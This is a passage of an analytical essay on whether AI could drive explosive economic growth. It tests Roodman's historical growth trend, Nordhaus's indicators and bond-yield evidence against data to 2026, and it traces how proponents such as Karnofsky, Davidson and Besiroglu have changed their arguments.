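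The bottleneck formula behind GATE can reproduce this result. If coding activity rises to 2.8 times its old level while other work stays the same, the formula gives 30% more releases when coding is about a third of the tasks involved. The remaining tasks might include deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing on changes with colleagues. If those stay fixed, even unlimited coding would raise releases by only about 80%. So the result fits the fairly mild bottlenecks that Epoch assumed and doesn't require Clancy's billion little bottlenecks.

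The step from releases to downloads may matter more, because people have limited time to try new software and a second app that does the same job as the first adds little. If so, automating the rest of programming would produce many more programs but not much more value. But downloads are a poor measure of value for software that a company writes for its own use, and programmers may not yet have reorganised their work around AI. The study shows why we should not forecast growth from a measure of coding speed, but it can't show what would happen if AI also took over design, testing and management.

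### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus devised a set of tests for whether an economy is approaching a growth explosion. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), a draft of the article he published in 2021, defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year. Nordhaus argues that rapid progress in computing will cause this only if information can readily replace other inputs, such as labour, energy and materials.

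He illustrates this with a simulated economy in which the number of workers stays fixed, capital becomes 10% more productive every year and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model* that this happens even though the rate of innovation stays the same. Capital accounts for a growing share of production, so its improvement adds more to growth. Wages also soar in the simulation, because output grows faster than the workers' share of it shrinks.

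If the American economy were on this path, several statistics should already be changing. The table compares Nordhaus's findings, from data up to about 2015, with more recent evidence.

| Expected sign | Nordhaus's finding | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear; it was close to 1 | Most studies still find that it is no higher than 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | No; growth in TFP peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% from 2000 to 2014 | Output per hour grew faster in 2025, for disputed reasons |
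| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes, but it would not reach 80% until about 2100 | Still rising, and still about seventy years from 80% |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No | No; CSIS finds slower growth in capital input |
| Rising share of computers and software in all capital | Yes, but it would take more than a century to dominate | Probably yes, given the spending on chips |
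| Unexplained productivity gains outside the computer industry | No | Unclear |

In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of income in American non-farm business at about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. That leaves about 46% for capital. If capital's share rose at the rate Nordhaus used, 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in the late 2090s, close to the date he calculated a decade ago.

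The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows Nordhaus's indicators as new data come in. It uses fixed rules to decide whether each indicator shows a takeoff and how strong the evidence is, which makes cherry-picking harder. It warns that positive results would be consistent with a coming explosion but wouldn't prove it. The update that Trammell and Korinek mention, with data to 2025, still found no sign of a coming explosion.

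These are sensible tests, but they are better at detecting a gradual change than a sudden one. The simulation holds the elasticity at 1.25, so capital's share rises for decades before growth takes off. If AI could soon do jobs that no machine can do now, the elasticity would jump, and extending past data in a straight line would not predict the jump. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's article, one participant objected that the method relies on fairly little data, all of it short-term, and on strong assumptions about how technology will change. He still counted the results as evidence against an explosion soon. He thought that growth that is already accelerating tends to keep accelerating, and that the recent stagnation should therefore add at least 20 to 40 years to Roodman's date.

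### What interest rates say about investors' expectations

Bond prices might give an earlier warning than output, because they reflect what investors expect. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If many investors expected AI to cause explosive growth, they would lend only at much higher real (after-inflation) interest rates. Expecting AI to kill everyone would also discourage saving and so raise rates. Long-term rates were low when they wrote, so they concluded that markets did not expect either outcome within thirty years.

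The standard formula behind this argument is

real interest rate = impatience + *θ* × expected growth

where *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1% and *θ* at 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%. If investors were certain of 20 more years of growth at 2% followed by ten years at 30%, the 30-year rate would be about 12%.

Investors who are unsure push the rate up much less than we might expect, as the following calculation with the same assumptions shows.

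| Chance that investors give the explosion | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| Certain | 12.3% |

A bond is worth very little in a world where everybody has become rich, so investors price it mainly for the world in which growth stays normal. The argument therefore counts strongly against markets confidently expecting explosive growth, but it is barely relevant to a probability like Davidson's 30%, which in any case covers the whole century.

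The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from about −0.5% at the end of 2021 to about 2.6% at the end of 2025. This rise of about three percentage points is larger than the formula gives for an increase in the probability of explosive growth from zero to 30%. But about two thirds of the rise came in 2022, when central banks were raising rates to fight inflation. ChatGPT was released only a month before the end of that year. Other causes can therefore easily move rates more than a moderate belief in explosive growth would.

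In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate AI's effect by looking at bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. Yields should have risen if each release had persuaded investors that explosive growth was coming, although the sample is small and bond yields react to a lot of other news.

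Yields rose again in 2026. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) describes investors in October as worried about rising bond yields and the AI boom's reliance on debt. Storm, writing in April, blamed higher rates on tariffs and the war. The boom can also raise rates directly, because companies that borrow huge sums for data centres compete with other borrowers for savings. This would happen even if lenders thought the data centres were a mistake. A rise in rates is therefore weaker evidence that explosive growth is coming than the lack of a rise would be that markets don't confidently expect it.

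### Davidson's doubts about 2040

Davidson doubted that explosive growth would come by about 2040, partly because of Nordhaus's tests, whose results have hardly changed. But in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, he expected data on machine learning to give the most warning, followed by data on computers in general and then national statistics. He pointed to a forecast of 42% annual growth in the deep learning market as a possible early sign, but noted that many small industries grow quickly for a time without affecting the world economy.

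AI is no longer so small, and it has grown faster than in that forecast. To estimate how long it could stay almost invisible in GWP, suppose AI spending starts at 0.7% of world output in 2026 and grows at a constant rate, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year.

| Yearly growth of AI spending | GWP growth passes 5% | GWP growth passes 30% | AI's share of output by then |
|---|---|---|---|
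| 40% | 2033 | 2045 | 73% |
| 50% | 2031 | 2040 | 57% |
| 78%, the rate planned for 2026 | 2029 | 2034 | 36% |

This calculation is not a forecast, because nobody could finance data centres on that scale unless AI already produced a large part of the world's goods and services, and technology firms already need outside money with spending at 0.7%. Industries also nearly always grow more slowly as they get larger, and Anthropic's revenue growth began to slow in the third quarter of 2026. But the calculation does show that national statistics offer little reassurance. On the fastest path, world growth passes 5% only about five years before it passes 30%, so ordinary growth in 2026 is mainly evidence that an explosion is unlikely before the early 2030s.

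Davidson's conclusion still looks right, though less secure than it was in 2021. Explosive growth by 2040 would require AI spending to grow by about 50% a year for another 14 years, or a change that does not depend on such spending, such as a software explosion followed by very rapid construction of robots. Both are possible, but there is no sign of either yet in output, total investment or interest rates. His other reason for doubt, that no potentially dominant sector was growing at explosive rates, no longer holds. If AI spending keeps growing by 50% or more a year, world growth should pass 5% by about 2031. If it hasn't, the case for explosive growth by 2040 will be much weaker.

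## What the proponents say now

World output has fallen far behind Roodman's curve since 2019, but hardly anyone who used the growth-trend argument has withdrawn it. Karnofsky was still repeating it in 2025, and Roodman reposted his paper in 2026 with the old data. Davidson now writes mostly about how AI might speed up research and manufacturing, and several others have also shifted toward these topics.

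People stop making an argument for many reasons, such as a new job or a more urgent topic, so silence is not evidence that they rejected it. Coefficient Giving's editor's note above Roodman's 2020 post that "some content may be outdated" is not evidence of rejection either. It is a standard label for articles from before the organisation changed its name. The same note appears above Davidson's 2021 post, and it contains no criticism of either post.

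### Roodman and Karnofsky

The May 2026 repost doesn't show whether Roodman would defend the model today, and he never endorsed the 2047 date. But his original post did address the objection that growth has been slow. He wrote that earlier slowdowns had each ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and that nobody could be sure whether this one was different. He also expected poorer countries to run out of room for catching up. Both remarks are reasonable, but the first could be used to explain away a slowdown of any length.

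In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky said that the simplest projection of past growth has the economy reaching an infinite growth rate this century. He did not consider this "a great thing to expect by default", because the demographic transition had broken the feedback loop. He said that AI that could do everything people do to advance science would restore the loop, and he put the chance of such AI this century at more than 50%.

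This is the conditional argument, which uses history to show what the feedback loop can do. Patel asked why the growth rate should matter when forecasting when someone will invent a particular technology. Karnofsky answered that it was "just one argument in the series" and that he would start with what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. He would turn to past growth if somebody accepted all that and still dismissed the conclusion as too crazy, because past growth shows that we already live in a very unusual period.

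He added that if growth was slow but accelerating in 1000 BCE, in the year zero and in 1000 CE, this would suggest a general pattern and perhaps further acceleration. This is the growth-trend argument itself, and it depends on the least reliable data. Christiano conceded in 2020 that the figures from 1 CE to 1500 were too noisy to be strong evidence.

Karnofsky's other use of history holds up better. He said that growth alone makes this one of about 80 especially significant centuries. That is close to the 82 centuries that the economy could grow at 2% a year before running out of atoms, so the number doesn't depend on ancient population figures. Someone who starts with a one in 80 chance that this century is the most important needs much less evidence to conclude that it is than someone who starts with one in a million.

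| Probability to reach | Strength of evidence needed, starting from 1 in 80 | Starting from 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 111,000 to 1 |
| 20% | 20 to 1 | 250,000 to 1 |
| 30% | 34 to 1 | 429,000 to 1 |

Evidence of 9 to 1 is nine times as likely to turn up if this century is the most important as if it is not. The comparison is a good answer to people who think the claim is absurd on its face. But it concerns importance of any kind, which could come from a war or the end of growth, and it gives all 80 centuries the same starting chance. When Patel suggested that the century of the Industrial Revolution might have a better claim to being the most important, Karnofsky agreed that, by growth standards, this century looks less special than the last one or two.

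By August 2025 Karnofsky was working at the AI company Anthropic, where he helped design its policy for managing the risks of more powerful systems, according to Clearer Thinking's *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025). Podcasts Distilled's summary of that interview, also titled *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025), quotes him as saying that anyone who extrapolates the whole trend "would project explosive growth", and that papers have made this argument. He added that one could also expect things to collapse. Roodman similarly concluded in 2020 that the human trajectory is unstable and could lead to either outcome.

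The projection has no date, and Karnofsky bases his timing on something else. Podcasts Distilled attributes to him a guess that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would follow six to twelve months after AI that can match the best human AI research teams. That guess depends on how quickly AI could improve itself, and the growth record offers no evidence about that. Since then he has also argued that AI safety now offers plenty of well-defined practical work, a claim that doesn't depend on historical growth either.

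### Davidson and the industrial explosion

Davidson had less to give up, because his 2021 report did not rely on Roodman's curve. When 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, interviewed him in May 2023, the host began the introduction by doubting that children being born today would ever have paid work. Davidson later joined Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. His staff page there lists twenty articles from March 2025 to October 2026. Going by their titles, eleven are about AI research speeding up or how far AI progress could go, two are about rapid growth in the physical economy, and none is about the historical growth curve.

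One of the twenty articles does discuss accelerating growth. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. He notes that growth has recently been roughly exponential, with countries doubling their output about every 30 years. Two economies that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative size, but if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the bigger one pulls away.

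To see how quickly this can happen, suppose the leader produces 60% of world output, the rest of the world acts as one economy, and both follow the hyperbolic formula with *B* equal to 1, so 1 divided by output falls by the same amount every year in both.

| Leader's output | Output of the rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 480 | 96 | 83% |
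| 960 | 107 | 90% |

The leader's economy doubles four times while the rest of the world's grows less than threefold. In practice, other countries would copy the leader's technology and trade with it, which would narrow the gap. Forethought also suggests that a country might seize resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson calls the piece speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

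In 2020, proponents cited accelerating growth as a pattern in old data that might continue. In his article, Davidson instead treats it as a property that an AI economy might have, and asks how it would affect the balance of power. His argument doesn't rely on the historical pattern, so someone who thinks that growth before 1800 was flat with a single jump can accept every step.

In January 2026 Davidson discussed the "industrial explosion" with the philosopher William MacAskill, his colleague at Forethought. They expect it to begin with AI directing human workers, continue with robots that build more robots, and end with machines that assemble products atom by atom. According to Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, they also considered the case for an economy that doubles every week and the limits that natural resources would impose. Hanson's growth modes gave a similar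 doubling time, 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, for the era after industry. That similarity is little confirmation of either figure, because an economy that doubled every week would grow more than a quadrillion-fold in a year, and neither rate could last more than a short time.

### Besiroglu and Erdil

Of the people who built the newer models, Besiroglu has been the most willing to use the historical record. He and Erdil wrote in their 2023 review that AI could "rekindle" the increasing returns behind past acceleration. He explained this further in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, recorded while he was still at Epoch. Like Davidson, he said a single theory explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth since.

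He acknowledged that the data were not very good, and called it an open question whether an AI explosion would be a new growth mode or a continuation of the old acceleration. He thereby retreated from calling explosive growth "right on trend", as Karnofsky did in 2021, but this weakens his argument little because it relies only on the theory. But if population had little to do with invention before 1800, as Garfinkel suspects, the theory explains only the steady growth since then, which several other theories also explain.

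In his interview, Besiroglu also described an example of the kind of evidence that was becoming dominant. To measure how much progress extra research effort produces in software, he and his colleagues studied Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers improve in public. When a volunteer proposes a change, the new version plays a series of games against the old one, and the change is adopted if the new version wins consistently enough. The researchers measured effort by the number of these tests, and progress by converting each gain in playing strength into the computing time it saved.

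They found that doubling the growth rate of effort on a chess program slightly less than doubles its rate of improvement. If machines did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would keep accelerating only if such a doubling of effort growth at least doubled the rate of improvement. The chess result falls just short of that threshold, while the estimate for AI software that Trammell and Korinek report is above it. A chess program may be a poor guide to AI research in general, but its log of every attempted improvement is more complete than any record we will ever have of the world's population in 400 BCE.

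In April 2025, after leaving Epoch, Erdil and Besiroglu appeared on an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast that covered explosive growth and reasons not to expect it. They thought that AI able to do everything people can was about three decades away. In Metacast's transcript, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they said that extrapolating from the share of the economy AI has automated would put such AI centuries away, because the share is still so small. They preferred to count the core abilities that AI still lacks and compare that with how many it had gained in the past ten or fifteen years.

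Their method has an obvious weakness, since there is no agreed list of core abilities and a missing one may become visible only when the others are in place. But the date it gives doesn't depend on GWP. Erdil and Besiroglu use history to support their theory of why growth would explode, and AI's record to estimate when it might.

### Cotra, Hanson and MacAskill

In 2020, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product grow by 20–30% a year. In an August 2022 update, she lowered the bar to AI that could automate most of the work in machine-learning research, and so make AI progress many times faster. Partly because of this change, her median date moved from about 2050 to about 2040.

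This bar is easier to check, since a company can measure how much of its research AI does. But a forecast about research no longer implies a forecast about growth, because AI could automate most machine learning research and leave GWP growing at 3% for years. Cotra's later dates and the dates from Roodman's curve therefore refer to different events, so comparing them requires care.

Of the proponents, Hanson has moved furthest from predicting an imminent growth explosion. In recent years he has argued that falling fertility will shrink the world's population and bring innovation to a halt. This follows from the same theory that explained the acceleration of growth, in which more people produce more ideas, so a shrinking population should produce fewer.

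As a rough calculation, suppose the number of researchers falls by 1% a year forever. All future research would then total 100 years' worth at today's level. If ideas get harder to find as fast as Bloom's team estimated, *A*³ rises in proportion to research effort, where *A* is the level of technology. Starting from technical progress of 1% a year, all that research would raise *A*³ towards four times its present value, so *A* would approach a limit only 59% above today's level.

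Hanson's fertility argument doesn't contradict his growth modes, because a halt could come first and a new mode later. But the UN projects that world population won't start to fall until the mid-2080s, and most of his estimates had the next mode beginning between 2067 and 2120. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote that he likes to extrapolate the automated share of the economy and so expects AI to take centuries, though he might put it differently. If they are right, he expects the halt long before the machines that could prevent it.

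MacAskill started from a similar worry. His 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, has a chapter on the risk that technological progress will stagnate as population growth slows and ideas get harder to find. AI that could do research was one possible way out. He had also written an article doubting that we live at an especially important time in history. By 2025 he was arguing that AI might bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. 80,000 Hours interviewed him about this and titled one section of the transcript "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

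That is the most open change of mind in the group. He moved towards expecting an explosion during years when world growth was ordinary, so growth figures can't have been the reason. His two positions are more consistent than they first appear, because both assume that progress depends on the number of minds doing research. He changed his view of how soon machines would supply them.

### A guide for general readers

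Many people met the growth-trend argument through 80,000 Hours, which published a summary of Karnofsky's series. Its article *This could be the most important century* was still online in September 2026 and still described how things look "to us in 2020". The article opens by saying that growth was under 0.1% a year for the first 99% of human history and has been above 2% since the Industrial Revolution, and it recommends Roodman's post and Davidson's report. But it relies on projections of computing power and on expert forecasts for its claim that transformative technology will probably arrive within our lifetimes.

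The charity's newer work draws on other sources. 80,000 Hours' 2025 compilation of interview highlights, *Bonus*, included Davidson on why he believes in explosive growth and Michael Webb on why he does not. Forethought reports that 80,000 Hours named Forethought's research as one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's problems, which puts extreme concentration of power second. Readers today could find either the old argument or the new ones, depending on which page they read.

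The table sorts these positions by what each person or organisation did with the historical trend after 2021. "Replaced" means they now give a different argument, whether or not they still believe the old one.

| Proponent | What they have said or done | Latest date | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Reposted the 2020 paper with data ending in 2019 and a median explosion in 2047 | May 2026 | Restated, without an update |
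| Karnofsky | The whole trend projects an explosion, though collapse is also possible; AI would have to restore the feedback loop | August 2025 | Restated |
| Davidson | Automated research and robots that build robots could cause very fast growth | September 2026 | Replaced |
| Cotra | AI that automates AI research is transformative enough | August 2022 | Replaced, as a definition |
| Hanson | Falling fertility will halt innovation | Since 2022 | Replaced, with the opposite forecast for the near term |
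| MacAskill | Moved from a fear of stagnation to expecting an intelligence explosion | January 2026 | Revised |
| Besiroglu and Erdil | History supports the theory; missing AI abilities give the date | April 2025 | Restated as support, replaced for timing |
| 80,000 Hours | The old summary still opens with growth history, while newer pages draw on Forethought | September 2026 | Restated in the old article, replaced in newer work |

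None of the proponents has strengthened the historical case since 2021. They have produced neither better population data nor a model that fits the past century more closely than Roodman's.

### What carries the case in 2026

Recent work on explosive growth still cites economic history, but usually only the last few decades or two centuries instead of ten thousand years. Jones and Tonetti measured American automation since 1950. Trammell and Korinek use the Industrial Revolution as evidence that growth can speed up. Coefficient Giving, which published Roodman's and Davidson's work under its old name, uses the Industrial Revolution to show how slowly new technology spreads. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026).

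That article supports the possibility of an AI-driven acceleration by pointing out that more economists now take it seriously and that investors are betting trillions of dollars on AI. For the bets to pay off, AI companies would need trillions in revenue, which Coefficient Giving says would imply a big acceleration of growth in the richest economies.

High AI revenue is weaker evidence of fast economic growth than it looks. Suppose AI companies took in an extra $3 trillion a year by 2031, about 3% of today's world output. If all of this were additional output, it would raise world growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year over the five years. If it were all American output, it would raise American growth by almost two points. Some of the revenue would replace spending on wages or older software, though customers may also get much more value from AI than they pay for. So investors could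 be right about AI even if growth were nearer 4% than 30%.

Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving has tried to estimate directly how fast an automated economy could grow. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate how long the economy would take to produce another copy of all its machines and materials if labour were free. In a July 2026 interview with Forethought, he put the answer at roughly a year, which he considers conservative because it allows for heavy regulation.

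We can compare this with the simple model of a fully automated economy, in which growth equals *sA* − *d*. Even if people reinvested everything they produced and only 5% of capital wore out each year, each unit of capital would have to yield 1.05 units of output a year for output to double annually, which is three and a half times the 0.3 used earlier as a starting value. Binder's figure is possible because a rapidly growing economy would use cheaper, more disposable infrastructure than ours, since a bridge that lasts a century is a waste when the economy will be many times larger in five years.

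Cheap infrastructure helps only up to a point because it wears out sooner. If 20% of it had to be replaced every year, each unit of capital would need to yield 1.2 units of output. The estimate also assumes that labour is already free, so it covers how fast growth could be but not when it would begin. But readers can check it against the tables and argue about particular industries, which is much harder to do with the law assumed to underlie a growth curve.

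Much of the remaining work, including that of Cunningham and colleagues, concerns whether AI can speed up its own development. One example is Davidson's September 2026 article, *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)*. Potlogea and Ho had earlier summarised the literature on explosive growth in a single lesson, that AI labour can multiply far more easily than human labour. None of these arguments depends on estimates of ancient population, such as whether the world had 168 million or 237 million people in 1 CE.

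### Why the argument changed

One explanation is that better evidence made the trend unnecessary. In 2020 nobody could observe AI doing research, so people had little except theory and history to judge whether growth might explode. By 2026 researchers could time AI systems on tasks that take people hours. Christiano was already looking to technology in 2020, and Davidson expected in 2021 that data on machine learning would give the earliest warning. They chose this kind of evidence before anyone knew what world output would do, so they can't have chosen it to escape a bad result.

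The other explanation, that people dropped the trend without checking how it had done, is also partly true. Rerunning Roodman's model with a figure for 2025 would take little work, and he designed it to measure its own errors, but the data in the 2026 version of the paper still end in 2019. In the 2023 interview, Karnofsky set aside the projection of infinite growth because of the demographic transition, which began in the nineteenth century and was just as good a reason in 2021. Two years after that interview he mentioned the projection again, but in the quoted passage he didn't say how it was faring.

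The first explanation fits Davidson and Cotra well, but it fits Karnofsky less well because he didn't stop using the trend. He mainly used it to show that radical change this century is not absurd, and six years of ordinary growth hardly affect that argument. But "on trend" is a stronger claim than "not absurd", and the figures since 2019 count against it. Nordhaus's tests have fared better in that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab keeps scoring them.

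Most of the capability trends behind the newer arguments cover only a few years, far less than the growth record, and extending them into the 2030s also assumes that nothing important will change. METR has already run out of tasks long enough to measure the newest systems. If one of these trends changes in the next few years, forecasters could again turn to other evidence without scoring the old forecast. Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of three decades and Karnofsky's of six to twelve months are at least specific enough to check.
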